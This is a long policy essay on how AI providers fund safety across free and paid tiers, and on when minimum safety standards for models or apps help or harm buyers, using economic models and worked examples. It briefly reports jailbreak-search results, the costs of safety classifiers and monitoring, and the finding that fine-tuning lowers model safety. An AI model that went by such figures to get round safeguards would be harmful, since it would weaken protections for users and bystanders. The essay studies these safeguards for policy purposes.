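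On these models, a company has little reason to behave well towards free users, since it earns nothing directly from them and loses nothing directly when they leave. A large provider that also sells subscriptions has more reason to keep its free tier safe, because a failure there could drive away paying customers. ChatGPT's free and paid models share the name GPT-6, so subscribers who read about a disaster on the free tier may doubt their own service. If a scandal led 1 per cent of ten million subscribers to cancel a $20 monthly plan, the company would lose $2 million a month. This is a reason to expect a big company's free tier to be safer than a stand-alone app at the same price. The incentive is weaker if the company sells its cheap product under another name, and an app maker with only one product doesn't have it.

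### Where the costs of AI safety fall

The cheap tier also benefits when a company can spread the cost of safety work across all its models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on many different forbidden requests. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million. The best attack the searches found against the first version of the safeguards succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and after OpenAI's fixes it succeeded on none. Luna, Terra and Sol share one basic monitoring system, so covering Luna does not raise the cost of improving that system.

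The running costs of classifiers, monitoring and human review can't be spread this way. The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested a system with one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. On a test set of jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons, the system cut the success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. It added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the researchers built the classifiers from Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model.

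A year later, the checks added very little to the cost of running a model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the first check with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe screens all traffic and sends only the suspicious part, about 5.5 per cent, to a Haiku-based classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. The new system needed 3.5 per cent of the computing that the older classifiers used. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds roughly 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the new system and found one serious weakness, a lower rate than for any earlier version.

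Other safeguards still use a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reported that in some launches as much as 16 per cent of total computing went to a model that reasons about whether content breaks the rules, which adds 19 per cent to the computing used for everything else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentioned the "significant compute cost" of monitoring Astra but gave no figure. So 1 per cent and 20 per cent are reasonable guesses at the low and high ends of the extra computing. At OpenAI's September list prices for developers, they add the following to the cost of a thousand short exchanges of 500 tokens each way.

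| Model | Price | 1% overhead adds | 20% overhead adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.30 | $0.003 | $0.06 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $6 | $0.06 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $30 | $0.30 | $6 |

For a free tier with 100 million users who each send 600 short messages a month, 1 per cent comes to $180,000 a month and 20 per cent to $3.6 million. Even the larger sum is only 3.6 cents per user a month.

A separate classifier costs the same whichever model it guards, so it adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheap model. Anthropic measured its 1 per cent figure against Opus, a large and expensive model. A seller could use a smaller classifier for a small model, but *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger classifiers were consistently harder to beat.

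The cost of human review is even more disproportionate for a cheap service. If a reviewer costs $1 per case and one exchange in 10,000 needs review, the average cost is a hundredth of a cent per exchange, which is a third of Luna's price and a third of 1 per cent of Astra's.

Small sellers can now avoid some of the fixed cost. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are free to download, and a developer can write a safety policy for them instead of collecting thousands of labelled examples. But the models still use computing power for every message they check. OpenAI warned that this makes them hard to use on all of a platform's content, and OpenAI itself uses a smaller classifier to choose which content they check. For a homework app that runs on a very cheap model, a careful check could cost more than generating the answer.

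### Is the bottom tier less safe on purpose?

These costs give a seller reason to train its cheap model well but spend less on checking each request. OpenAI's models roughly fit this pattern. It gave GPT-6 Luna and Sol the same types of training as Astra, but used its new monitoring only for Astra. It also had a safety reason for the difference, since Astra is the only one of the three it rates "Critical", its highest level, for hacking ability.

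OpenAI's protections depend on the model rather than on what the customer pays, which suggests that it is not weakening its free tier's protections to sell subscriptions. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, free users of Codex, its coding tool, got the mid-priced Terra, while subscribers could choose between Terra and Luna. Terra came with the classifiers that watch a model's internal activity and Luna did not, so free users had a safeguard that subscribers who chose Luna lacked.

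Luna's lack of a classifier is still the most suspicious omission, because running costs don't explain it well. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. OpenAI's version may cost more to run, and whatever it flags needs further review. It also has to be trained separately for each model, but Luna is used so heavily that training would add very little to the cost of each request. OpenAI says it fits safeguards to what each model can do. This explanation is convincing for hacking, where Luna is weak, but less so for virology, where it scored almost as well as Sol.

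Even if the omission was a mistake, it differs from the kind Mussa and Rosen describe, in which a seller makes its cheap product worse to push buyers up a tier. Few subscribers would pay extra for a classifier that screens for bioweapons content, so leaving it off the free model sells no subscriptions. The classifier mostly protects people who don't use the service, and a seller can neglect them without any plan to sell upgrades.

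A company is more likely to degrade accuracy deliberately, since subscribers do pay for it and free users get more wrong answers. But Sol costs developers twenty times as much as Luna, so even a company that didn't want to degrade its free service would give free users the smaller model. OpenAI's behaviour this autumn is mild evidence that cost is the reason. It moved free users to a better and cheaper version of Luna within weeks of having one. A monopolist following Mussa and Rosen's model might have held the new version back, but OpenAI has rivals, and an unhappy free user can switch to another company's free chatbot instead of paying for an upgrade.

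## When does a minimum standard help buyers, and when does it price them out?

Sellers can have good commercial reasons to skimp on quality. Banning poor products helps buyers in some markets, but in others it only takes away a bargain. Economists have learned to tell these markets apart mostly by building small models and changing one assumption at a time.

### When buyers can't judge quality

Hayne Leland opened the debate in 1979 with *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, in which he took Akerlof's problem of hidden quality and asked what happens if a government bans the worst sellers. As the blog Healthcare Economist explains the model, the sellers are doctors who all charge the same fee. The better doctors could earn more in other work, so they leave first when the fee is low.

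Suppose a town has 100 healers whose quality scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and each can treat one patient a day. A healer who scores 50 could earn $25 a day elsewhere, and one who scores 100 could earn $100, because pay elsewhere rises with the square of the score. There are 200 possible patients. The most eager would pay $2 for each point of average quality, and the others would pay less, in even steps down to nothing. In the table, the patients' gain is what treatment is worth to them minus the fee. The total gain is the patients' gain plus whatever healers earn above what they could earn elsewhere.

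| Lowest score allowed | Healers at work | Average score | Fee | Patients' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 33 | $44 | $741 | $2,716 |
| 20 | 64 | 52 | $71 | $1,070 | $3,648 |
| 40 | 59 | 69 | $98 | $1,209 | $3,970 |
| 60 | 40 | 80 | $128 | $640 | $3,147 |
| 70 | 30 | 85 | $145 | $383 | $2,528 |

With no minimum standard, the best 33 healers work elsewhere. A minimum of 20 removes the 20 worst healers. Patients will then pay more because they know the average has risen, and the higher fee brings back 17 of the good healers, so only three fewer patients get treatment. The patients who wanted treatment least lose a little, but patients as a group gain 44 per cent. At a minimum of 60, patients as a group are worse off than with no minimum, and at 70 the town as a whole is worse off too.

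Leland proved that, under his assumptions, some minimum standard is always better than none, but he did not prove that a high one is. The blog Healthcare Economist lists three conditions that make licensing more valuable: customers care a lot about differences in quality, they keep buying when the price rises, and extra quality is cheap to supply. According to the blog, medicine probably meets the first two but not the third. Leland accepted that other policies, such as certification, might do better, because certification informs patients without banning anyone from practicing.

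He also concluded that a profession that sets its own floor will probably set it too high. In the example, a healer who scores 80 earns $71 with a floor of 20 and $128 with a floor of 60, so every healer who is sure to pass has a reason to vote for the higher floor. Large AI companies that helped write a safety test would have the same incentive. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, were more hopeful about self-regulation. They found that sellers may want to set and enforce standards out of self-interest, and that the incentive is stronger when the group is small and its members are cheap to monitor.

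Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Leland that hidden quality generally makes a market work worse, and that a minimum standard may or may not be worthwhile. But he showed that Leland's stronger claims depend on which suppliers have the best alternatives. If good suppliers have the worst alternatives, a low price drives out the bad ones first, quality isn't generally too low, and a minimum standard isn't always an improvement. Parts of the AI market may fit this case. GPT-6 Luna is very cheap and comes from a company that spends heavily on safety training, so falling prices don't obviously drive out careful sellers first. Metzger also found no general case for rules on inputs such as education.

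### When buyers can judge it

Many minimum standards cover qualities buyers can see, such as the size of a peach. Bockstael (1984), in *The Welfare Implications of Minimum Quality Standards*, showed that when buyers can judge quality before they pay, a minimum standard always reduces the total benefit to buyers and sellers. This holds even if growers can sell rejected produce elsewhere, such as to a juice factory. She suggested that some producers lobby for these standards because they profit from them at other people's expense.

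A worked example shows who loses from a minimum standard. Suppose many sellers compete, so prices equal costs, and a product of quality *s* costs *s*² per customer to supply. Buyers' taste for quality, *t*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each buyer gains *t* × *s* minus the price. A buyer does best by choosing quality *t*/2, so someone with a taste of 0.3 buys quality 0.15 for 0.0225 and gains 0.0225.

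Now the government bans any product with quality below 0.2, the level that costs 0.04. The buyer with a taste of 0.3 has to buy a better product than they wanted and gains only 0.02. Anyone with a taste below 0.2 stops buying, because the cheapest legal product costs more than it is worth to them. People with tastes above 0.4 were already buying something better and are unaffected. The total loss is only 1.6 per cent of what all buyers gained before, but it falls entirely on the 40 per cent who care least about quality, who lose a quarter of their combined gains. Economists often treat taste, *t*, as a stand-in for income, since richer people will usually pay more for the same improvement.

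If buyers can't see quality at all, the same floor helps them overall. Without it, no seller could charge extra for a better product, so every seller would supply the worst and nobody would gain anything from the market. A floor of 0.2 would create 77 per cent of the benefit that buyers would get if they could see quality. Even the best floor, one-third, would price out a third of the population while creating 89 per cent of that benefit.

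Preventing harm to bystanders can also justify a floor. If each sale of a product with quality below 0.2 did 0.01 of damage to a bystander, the total damage would be three times what buyers lose from the floor. The floor would then be worth having, as long as the people it excluded didn't turn to something more dangerous.

Chambers and Weiss (1990), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information*, explained Bockstael's result by noting that when buyers know what they are getting and there is no other market failure, a minimum standard can only narrow their choices. They then argued that even when quality is hidden, a minimum standard is never part of the best policy, provided better products cost more to make. In their ideal scheme, each grower's payment depends on how much fruit they sell. Good growers prove their quality by selling less than a bad grower would find worthwhile,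 and a minimum standard interferes with that signal.

This objection is weaker than it sounds. Chambers and Weiss accepted Leland's finding that a minimum standard can improve on an unregulated market, but they compared the standard with a scheme in which a government would have to set a payment for every quantity. They also assumed that no outsider, including the government, can verify quality. If that were true, nobody could enforce a minimum standard. But regulators can test AI services, though imperfectly.

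### How a floor can lower prices

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found that a minimum standard can benefit every buyer even when buyers see quality perfectly. Unlike the competitive market above, his model has only a few sellers, and better quality costs them a fixed sum and nothing extra per customer, as safety training does.

Chen and Serfes (2011), in *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability*, write out a version with two sellers. Tastes again run evenly from 0 to 1, and a seller pays *s*²/2 once to develop a product of quality *s*. The sellers choose their qualities and then their prices. Call the better product 1 and the cheaper one 2. A buyer chooses the better product if their taste is above (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂), and buys nothing if it is below *p*₂/*s*₂. When each seller sets its best price given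 the other's, the prices are

*p*₁ = 2*s*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₂)/(4*s*₁ − *s*₂)

*p*₂ = *s*₂(*s*₁ − *s*₂)/(4*s*₁ − *s*₂).

Both price formulas include the quality gap, *s*₁ − *s*₂. If the products were identical, every buyer would choose the cheaper one and the sellers would undercut each other until the price reached zero. So the sellers keep their qualities far apart, and the cheaper seller offers less than a fifth of the other's quality even though a modest improvement would cost it little. A minimum standard forces the two qualities closer together. The table gives the results, and its last column shows what happens if the cheaper seller leaves the market.

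| | No floor | Floor of 0.07 | Floor of 0.096 | One seller left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, cheaper product | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.096 | – |
| Quality, better product | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.264 | 0.250 |
| Price, cheaper product | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.017 | – |
| Price, better product | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.125 |
| Price per unit of quality, cheaper | 0.213 | 0.195 | 0.175 | – |
| Price per unit of quality, better | 0.425 | 0.391 | 0.350 | 0.500 |
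| Share of people who buy | 78.7% | 80.5% | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Buyers' total gain | 0.0432 | 0.0496 | 0.0581 | 0.0313 |
| Profit, cheaper seller | 0.0015 | 0.0012 | 0.0000 | – |
| Profit, better seller | 0.0244 | 0.0208 | 0.0160 | 0.0313 |

With a quality floor of 0.07, the better seller raises its own quality slightly to set itself apart from its rival, but it can't restore the old gap because each further improvement costs more than the last. The products are now closer in quality, so the sellers compete harder, and the better product's price falls even though its quality has improved. The cheaper product's price rises by a third, but its quality rises by 45 per cent, so it is better value. A buyer with a taste for quality of 0.2, who would buy nothing without the floor, now buys. Buyers gain more than the sellers lose, so their combined gain rises too.

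In theory, the first tiny rise in the minimum standard helps the cheaper seller, because its rival raises its own quality and competes with it less directly. That gain disappears before the minimum reaches 0.05, and by 0.07 the cheaper seller has lost a fifth of its profit. Slightly above 0.096 it makes a loss and closes. The remaining seller then chooses a quality of 0.25, charges 0.125 and serves half the population. Buyers as a group end up 28 per cent worse off than with no minimum.

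The best floor for buyers in this market is therefore just below the level at which the market collapses. At 0.096, buyers gain a third more than with no rule, but at 0.097 they lose. To set the best floor, a regulator would have to know the cheaper seller's costs very precisely, and the seller has no reason to report them honestly. A floor of 0.07 gives up more than half of the possible gain but leaves a wide margin for error.

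The better seller's profit nearly doubles when its rival closes, so it may want to drive the rival out. Suppose the minimum quality is 0.095, which the cheaper seller can just survive if the better product stays at 0.264. If the better seller cut its quality to 0.252, the products would be more alike, prices would fall and the rival would lose money. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, credits this point to Stefan Lutz. Lambertini and Scarpa (1999), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour*, also found that a minimum standard can make predation possible.

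### When quality costs more for every customer

Ronnen's finding that a minimum standard helps buyers depends on quality being a fixed cost. *Duopoly and Quality Standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) studies costs that rise with every customer, as the cost of running classifiers does. It assumes that everyone buys, so a standard cannot price anyone out in its model. According to *Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly* (Kuhn, 2000), buyers as a group still lose in that model if the better seller responds to the standard by raising its own quality a lot. The gap between the products then widens again, so competition no longer holds prices down, and both sellers' costs have risen.

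*Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion* (Ecchia and Lambertini, 1995) calculates the minimum standard that produces the largest total benefit in the same kind of market. This standard helps people who buy the cheaper product and hurts the rest. It could also make it harder for the two sellers to fix prices, if customers are rich enough.

The follow-up paper, *Full vs Partial Market Coverage with Minimum Quality Standards*, lets people stop buying. For tastes from 0 to 1 and a cost of *s*² per customer at quality *s*, the cheaper seller offers a quality of 0.199 at a price of 0.075 when there is no floor. The best floor raises these to 0.282 and 0.117, so the price rises proportionally more than the quality. The share of people who buy falls from 62 to 59 per cent. Buyers as a group still gain 13 per cent, but the higher-quality seller loses so much that the total benefit rises by less than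 1 per cent. This is the most any floor can achieve here, and it is a very small gain to set against the people who lost the product.

A requirement for better safety training is closer to Ronnen's model, and a requirement to check every message is closer to this one. The difference may matter less now that the newest classifiers are cheap to run, but it still matters for human review.

All of these models give each seller one product, but an AI company with several tiers can respond to a floor by dropping the lowest. In the earlier example based on Mussa and Rosen's model, the monopolist chose two points of quality for its cheap version. With a floor of four points, selling both versions would earn it no more than selling only the better one, so at any higher floor it would drop the cheap one. Even while the cheap version is still sold, the frugal customer gains nothing from a higher floor,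 because the monopolist charges them the full value of what they get. The keen customer does gain, because the price of the better version falls from $32 to $28 as the floor rises from two points to four.

### Four ways the good news can fail

Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept Ronnen's fixed costs but had firms decide how much to supply and let the price adjust, as a company might if it had already rented a fixed amount of computing. Even a mild floor then reduces the total benefit to buyers and sellers. In Pezzino's figures, when sellers compete on price, each 0.01 added to a mild floor is worth about 0.0028 to buyers and costs sellers 0.0016. When they compete on quantity, buyers gain only 0.0010, sellers lose 0.0014, and slightly fewer people buy because the cheaper product's price rises faster than its quality.

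A third seller causes a different problem, which Scarpa studied in 1998. Without a floor, three sellers who compete on price offer qualities of about 0.253, 0.050 and 0.0095, and 91 per cent of people buy. When a floor raises the quality of the cheapest product, the middle seller improves its own product to stay distinct from it, which brings it closer to the top one. The top seller then earns less from being the best, so it cuts its quality, and the average quality people buy falls. Buyers still gain overall, but every seller loses and the total benefit falls a little.

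The more sellers a market has, the lower the minimum standard that forces the cheapest one to close. With three sellers, the cheapest has to close once the standard reaches about 0.019, which is well below the quality that the cheaper of two sellers would choose without any rule. If the two remaining sellers then behaved as two sellers normally do, the share of people who buy would drop from 91 to 79 per cent.

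Pezzino adds that a national government may leave foreign sellers' lost profits out of the total. Most floors that look wasteful in his three-seller market then become worthwhile for that country, unless the only foreign firm is the cheapest one. Many governments that might regulate chatbots have no large provider at home, so they could reasonably favour a stricter floor than the United States would.

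Kuhn objects that in many markets the cheap seller earns most of the profit, while in Ronnen's model the better seller does. In Kuhn's model, every buyer gets a basic benefit from the product that doesn't depend on its quality, and higher quality raises the cost of serving each customer. When buyers care mainly about the basic benefit, the low-quality seller earns more, and a minimum standard always reduces both sellers' profits and the total benefit.

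For example, suppose a product gives everyone 50 cents of basic benefit, buyers value each point of quality at anywhere from nothing to $1.10, and each point costs the seller $1 per customer. One seller offers one point for $1.20, and the other offers three points, the technical maximum, for $3.20. The cheaper seller earns three times as much as its rival. A minimum standard of 1.2 points raises the cheaper product's price to $1.39 and lowers the other's to $3.18. The share of people who buy falls from 36 to 33 per cent, both sellers earn less, and buyers as a group lose about 3 per cent. People who buy the better product gain a little, so they may well support the rule.

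Free chatbots fit Kuhn's description better than Ronnen's in one respect, because most people use them for the basic service and many would hardly notice an improvement in safety. But Kuhn's model leaves out harm to outsiders and quality that buyers can't see, and he says either could justify a minimum standard.

Ronnen's model also assumes that sellers obey the standard. Chen and Serfes cite a finding that a third of California's nursing homes still failed the state's minimum staffing rule three years after it took effect. They changed the model so that an inspector measures quality with some random error and fines a seller in proportion to its shortfall. The cheaper seller then usually improves a little but stays below the standard. The better seller may be closer to the standard and so have more reason to improve, because a small improvement does more to reduce its risk of a mistaken fine.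 If the standard is already strict, raising it further can widen the gap in quality between the products, which raises prices and reduces the number of buyers.

In Chen and Serfes's numerical example, the harm begins when the minimum standard rises above about 0.22, while the cheaper seller is offering 0.05. The effects are tiny, partly because the fines are too, so the example shows that a higher standard can switch from helping to hurting but reveals little about how much that would matter. They also found that a bigger fine can help in exactly the cases where a higher standard hurts. More accurate inspection has mixed effects. It pushes a seller below the standard to improve, but a seller above it can lower its quality because it no longer needs a safety margin against failing by chance.

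### What to check in a real market

For any product, a regulator would want to know what buyers can see, whether safety is a fixed cost or adds to the cost of each sale, how close the cheapest acceptable seller is to going out of business, and whether a test can tell good sellers from bad. The answers differ a lot across cheap AI services.

Talking toys come closest to Leland's case. Parents can't judge how a toy will respond to a frightened child, and many would presumably pay a few dollars more for a safer one if they could tell the difference. Testing a toy before sale is mostly a fixed cost, which helps keep prices low as long as it doesn't drive sellers out of the market. But many toy makers are small, and a $100,000 test adds $10 per toy for a maker that sells 10,000. A shared test of the underlying model would lower that cost, though it would miss any instructions the toy maker had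 added.

The market for discount hosting is closer to a competitive one, in which prices equal costs, so a minimum standard would raise prices for all discount hosts' customers. Those customers would benefit where the standard stopped a host from secretly compressing a model, but a requirement to run classifiers would have to be justified by the harm it prevented to other people. In the earlier scam example, a classifier prevented losses of more than 80 times its cost, which would easily justify the requirement, but the requirement would not be justified if the expected harm were a hundred times smaller.

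A misuse rule seems to pose little risk of pricing out users of a big company's free tier. Even by the high estimate, the extra computing costs 3.6 cents per user a month, and the company is not close to shutting down. A minimum accuracy standard is riskier because accuracy is part of what subscribers pay for. If the standard required accuracy close to the paid model's, the company could comply by ending the free tier.

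Measurement is a problem for all three. A chatbot can give a safe answer and then an unsafe one to the same question, so any test score includes some luck. Testing a chatbot is much more like inspecting a nursing home than measuring a car's fuel consumption, and this favours a moderate standard with heavy fines over a strict one with light fines.

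## Should a standard bind the model's developer or the app built on it?

A regulator who wants safer talking toys can test each toy or test the model that writes its replies. Most cheap AI products pose the same choice, because one firm trains the model and another adds a character, some instructions and a payment page. The two firms share the work of making the product safe, so a rule that binds one also changes how much of that work the other has reason to do. Older economic models of minimum standards, in which each seller makes its whole product, don't cover this.

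### How a floor can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one provider and one app maker. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the provider, the app maker or both. The firms then agree how to split the app's future revenue. After that, the provider trains the model to some level of safety, and the app maker decides how much safety to add. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

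In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue rises in proportion to it. Let *g* be the safety the provider supplies, *s* the safety of the finished app and δ the provider's share of revenue. With every other parameter set to one, the profits are

provider: δ*s* − *g*²

app maker: (1 − δ)*s* − (*s* − *g*)².

Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it contributes, so each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. If the firms split revenue evenly, the app maker adds 0.25 whatever level it inherits, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The provider contributes 0.25 for the same reason, so the finished app has a safety level of 0.5.

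Now suppose the regulator requires the finished app to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeds, and requires nothing of the provider. The provider knows that the app maker must reach 0.4 even without its help. If it stops investing, it loses 0.05 of revenue but saves 0.0625 of cost, so it stops, and the app becomes less safe than it was with no rule. The table applies the paper's formulas to an even split.

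| Floor on provider | Floor on finished app | Provider supplies | App maker adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | App maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
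| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the provider and the app split revenue evenly, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the app alone lowers safety. A floor below 0.375 doesn't, because the provider would lose too much revenue by withdrawing. A floor of 0.5 or above can't lower safety, because it requires at least the level the firms already provided. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split in which both firms get some revenue, some floor just below the unregulated level lowers safety. The range of floors that do so is wider when the provider takes a larger share.

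The damage is smaller if the firms choose their split once they know the rule, as they do in the full game. In the paper's own example, where the floor is 0.49, the split that maximises joint profit gives the provider about 88 per cent of revenue. The provider supplies 0.245, almost as much as before, and the app maker earns nothing. With a floor of 0.4, choosing the split this way avoids the problem. The firms earn more together if the provider takes just under 40 per cent, and with so small a share it prefers to keep investing, so safety stays at 0.5. With these numbers, only floors above about 0.44 still backfire. A cheap app that pays a provider's list price is unlikely to get such a deal.

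Setting minimum standards for both firms can work much better. If the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the finished app, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third. The firms don't reach this outcome on their own because the app maker moves last. Once the provider has supplied 0.5, the app maker earns a profit of 0.313 if it adds 0.25, but only 0.25 if it adds the 0.5 it promised. A provider that expects this won't supply 0.5. The law makes both promises binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms ask for regulation.

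The height of the floors still matters, because floors of 1 and 2 would eliminate both firms' profits. In the table, a floor of 1 on the app alone produces the same safety as the pair of floors, but the provider takes all the profit, which gives it a selfish reason to prefer rules that bind only apps.

The paper's fuller version lets firms invest in performance as well as safety. In one example with a provider and three app makers, a minimum standard for the apps alone lowered safety in two of the three apps. Adding a minimum standard for the provider prevented this. The work has since appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Laufer cautions in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the paper's model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

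### When competing apps make up the shortfall

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that serves several competing app makers, and reaches a different result. The provider trains its model first. Each app maker then bargains with it over a fee, decides how much extra safety data to buy, and competes for customers. Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agency money through lost reputation or fines, and are less common when the model is trained on more safety data.

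Let *x* be the total safety data behind the finished app, counting the useful part of the provider's data as well as the app maker's own. An app maker that buys all of it chooses *x* to minimise

*bA*/*x*^β + λ*x*.

The first term is the cost of accidents and the second is the cost of data at λ per unit. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows, *b* measures how much accidents add to the cost of each sale when data is scarce, and *A* is the profit the firm loses when its cost per sale rises by one. The firm stops buying when the last unit of data saves exactly what it costs, which happens at

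*x* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

With β = 1, *bA* = 100 and λ = 1, the firm chooses 10. It then loses 10 to accidents and spends 10 on data. A floor of 8 changes nothing. A floor of 15 cuts accident losses to 6.67 but raises data spending to 15, so the total rises from 20 to 21.67.

If the provider has already supplied the equivalent of 2.5, the app maker buys only 7.5 and still ends at 10. Safety work by the provider therefore saves money for every app at once. But the provider pays for that work before it bargains over fees and recovers only part of the saving.

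Suppose there are ten such apps and the provider captures half of each app's saving through a flat fee. Its data suits each app less well than the app's own, so *n* units of it are worth only √*n* units of the app's data. The provider stops at 6.25 units, worth 2.5 to each app, but the total cost to the provider and the apps would be lowest at 25 units, worth 5 to each app. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, since the apps would pay jointly for more training but each bargains alone. In his model, charging by the token, as providers usually do with small developers, makes the underinvestment worse.

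A floor of 25 on the provider solves the problem. Each app saves 2.5 on data and pays 1.25 more in fees. The provider collects 12.5 more from the ten apps but spends 18.75 more on data, so it loses 6.25. A floor of 100 would cost it 56.25, and if it was earning less than that, it would leave the market and all ten apps would lose the model.

Neither floor makes the finished apps safer. Their safety stays at 10 because each app maker buys less data as the provider supplies more. In this model, a floor on the provider improves final safety only once it exceeds what the app makers would have chosen anyway. Reaching 15 with a floor on the provider would take 225 units and cost the provider almost 219 more, while a floor of 15 on the apps would add about 17 to the total cost. The provider would pay half of that increase through lower fees.

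With a thousand such apps, the provider would voluntarily train to a level worth about 29 to each, and no app would need to add anything. A widely used model such as GPT-6 Luna is presumably closer to this case, which is another reason to expect a popular cheap model to be well trained.

### Why only one model backfires

In Tsoy's model, a weak floor is harmless because apps aim for a final level of safety and already make up whatever the provider leaves out. A provider that cuts its training gets the same finished product with or without the rule. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the app maker adds a fixed amount of safety, so a cut by the provider normally makes the finished product less safe and reduces revenue. A floor forces the app maker to make up the difference, so the provider can cut its training without that loss of revenue.

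The timing of the bargain between provider and app maker also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the provider agrees on its share of revenue before training the model, so it can skimp on training without losing any of that share. In Tsoy's, the two bargain after training, so a provider that skimps gets a lower fee because the app maker has to buy more data.

A bank that tests its chatbot until it meets an internal target behaves like Tsoy's firms. A companion app's owner who writes a page of instructions and launches it is closer to Laufer and colleagues' app maker, so the app is more likely to suffer from a weak minimum standard. But that harm arises only if the model's provider finds it worthwhile to train the model less. A provider that also sells the model to thousands of unregulated apps and uses it in its own chatbot would save little by training it less in response to a standard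 that covers a few toys. The danger is greater with a specialised model, such as one for medical apps, if the standard covers most of its customers.

### A bargain app on a good model and on a bad one

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic harm. This matters because its app makers invest in safety only to avoid costs that fall on them. If a firm in the example bore a hundredth of the accident costs, its safety target would drop from 10 to 1, the AI model's safety before anyone buys extra data. An app maker is in roughly this position when its product helps a poisoner, since the victim is unlikely to trace the harm back to the app. An app built on a well-trained model still inherits the resistance to misuse that the provider built in for all its customers, but one built on a poorly trained open-weight model inherits very little, and its maker has no reason to add more.

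He also assumes that firms are identical, so a floor raises each one's costs by the same amount, but real firms differ in size. For a small app with *bA* = 9, the best level is 3, and a floor of 15 raises its costs by 9.6, nearly six times the increase for the larger firm. If the provider has already supplied the equivalent of 12, the increase is only 2.85. A strict floor on apps therefore raises a small firm's costs much less if the firm starts from a well-trained model.

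Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption for one provider and a stronger one for thousands of apps. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, warns that downstream firms are so numerous and varied that regulating them directly may be impractical. It predicts that rules will have to make the original developers guard against later modifications. This is hard for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and the developer may be in another country. In practice, the regulator could then act only against the app maker or the host that runs the model.

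Tsoy's main results measure welfare as firms' profits plus what customers gain from buying, leaving out the harm that accidents do to customers. His finding that a strict floor can lower welfare is therefore a weak argument against a strict floor on toys. An appendix adds the missing harm, and more safety data then has two opposing effects. It prevents accidents, but it also makes the product cheaper to supply, so people use it more and suffer more of the accidents that no amount of data prevents. For an app on a poorly trained model, most of the harm is probably preventable, and the case for more training is strong. For an app on a well-trained model, extra data may do little about a larger share of the remaining harm, such as dependence on a companion designed to encourage it.

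### Apps that remove safety

Both economic models assume that an app maker can add safety to the model it receives but can't remove any. In practice, app makers can also make a model less safe, sometimes unintentionally. *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (2026) tested models after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and found that every one was far less safe than the original. The paper attributes the size of the drop to its particular training data, so it may not be typical, but the result shows that a model can pass a test at the provider and fail it in the finished app.

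An app maker's instructions can also make a model less safe without any retraining. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes more generally that some risks arise only when a firm connects a model to particular tools for a particular use. That firm may struggle to manage them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the companies adapting models are often smaller and less technically able than the developers, and argues against putting the whole burden on either group, because neither sees how the complete product works.

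The division of labour suggests that each standard should bind the company whose work it covers. Resistance to jailbreaks is expensive to build and every app on the model uses it, so binding the developer means it only has to be built once. The app maker's choices determine whether users become emotionally dependent, or how a toy replies to a frightened child, so only a test of the finished product will catch problems there. That test should require more than the better apps already achieve, because a lower standard can backfire.

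A minimum standard for the finished product would also cover cheap apps built on badly trained open-weight models, which a standard for model providers might miss. The owner of such an app could comply by paying for extra safety training, but would probably find it cheaper to switch models. At GPT-6 Luna's price, switching would add little to many apps' bills.

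## Did occupational licensing make services safer?

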